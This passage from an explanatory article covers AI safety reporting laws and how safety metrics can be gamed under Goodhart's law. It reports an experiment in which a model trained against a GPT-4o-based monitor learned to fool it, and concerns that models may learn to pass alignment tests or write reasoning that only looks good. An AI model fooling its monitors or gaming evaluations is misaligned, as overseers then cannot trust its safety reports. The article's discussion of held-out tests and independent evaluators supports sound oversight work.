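| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published safety framework that companies must keep up to date | Within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers |

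None of the three requires every company to use the same test, number of attempts or judge. Regulators will therefore receive a series of reports from each company but may be unable to tell whether its models are safer than another company's, or than its own from two years earlier.

The European code contains a relative test, similar to the French railway rule. A company can skip some of the usual evaluation, including the part done by independent evaluators, if it shows that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the full process. Unlike ordinary comparisons between system cards, this test also requires the company to have already shown that the reference model's risks are acceptable.

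California will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports each year from 2027. The summaries will have the same problem as other incident counts, so the state could make them more informative by also collecting figures on how much companies use their models and how closely they monitor them.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target?

Publishing a measure gives companies a reason to improve their scores on it, and the scores may then improve more than what they are meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that all fail on 2% of harmful requests, tests each on 1,000 requests, and releases the one with the best score. The average version will fail about 20 times, but the best of the ten will usually fail only about 13 times, by luck. The developer would report a failure rate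 of 1.3%, about a third below the true rate, although the released version is no safer than the others.

Training can have a stronger effect than selection. METR describes an experiment in which researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, which was probably many times larger, and the model learned to fool it. A developer who trained a model this way would see fewer flags and might conclude that the model had become safer. Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report that its training had exposed models' chains of thought to grading, which could similarly teach them to write reasoning that looks good.

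Anthropic argues in the same report that its models have not simply learned to pass its alignment tests. Mowshowitz isn't convinced, because people who know what they will measure tend to optimize for it, even if they never train a model on the test itself. Claude raised the same concern in a review that Anthropic included in the report. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the review, though one by the company's own model is hardly independent.

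A company can also meet a target by changing it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. It said the new wording tracked the threat better, but Mowshowitz worries that it focuses too narrowly on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects AI companies to rewrite the threshold. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks companies should be prepared to make some sacrifice first, especially when a release is waiting.

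The simplest remedy is to keep some tests out of development. In the example with ten versions, the developer could choose the version that scores best on the first 1,000 requests and then publish its score on another 1,000. That score would average 2%, the true rate. The second set has to stay secret and can be used only a few times, because each decision based on it makes it part of the selection.

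Testers can also check their own methods. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models to find out whether its alignment tests would expose them. Passing a test that catches most of these models is better evidence of safety than passing one that has only been used on models everyone believed to be safe. However, models trained to be misaligned may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

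Outsiders can help by choosing tests that the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. The evaluators could run new tests on old models and look for failures that published metrics don't count, provided the company can't remove them for what they find.
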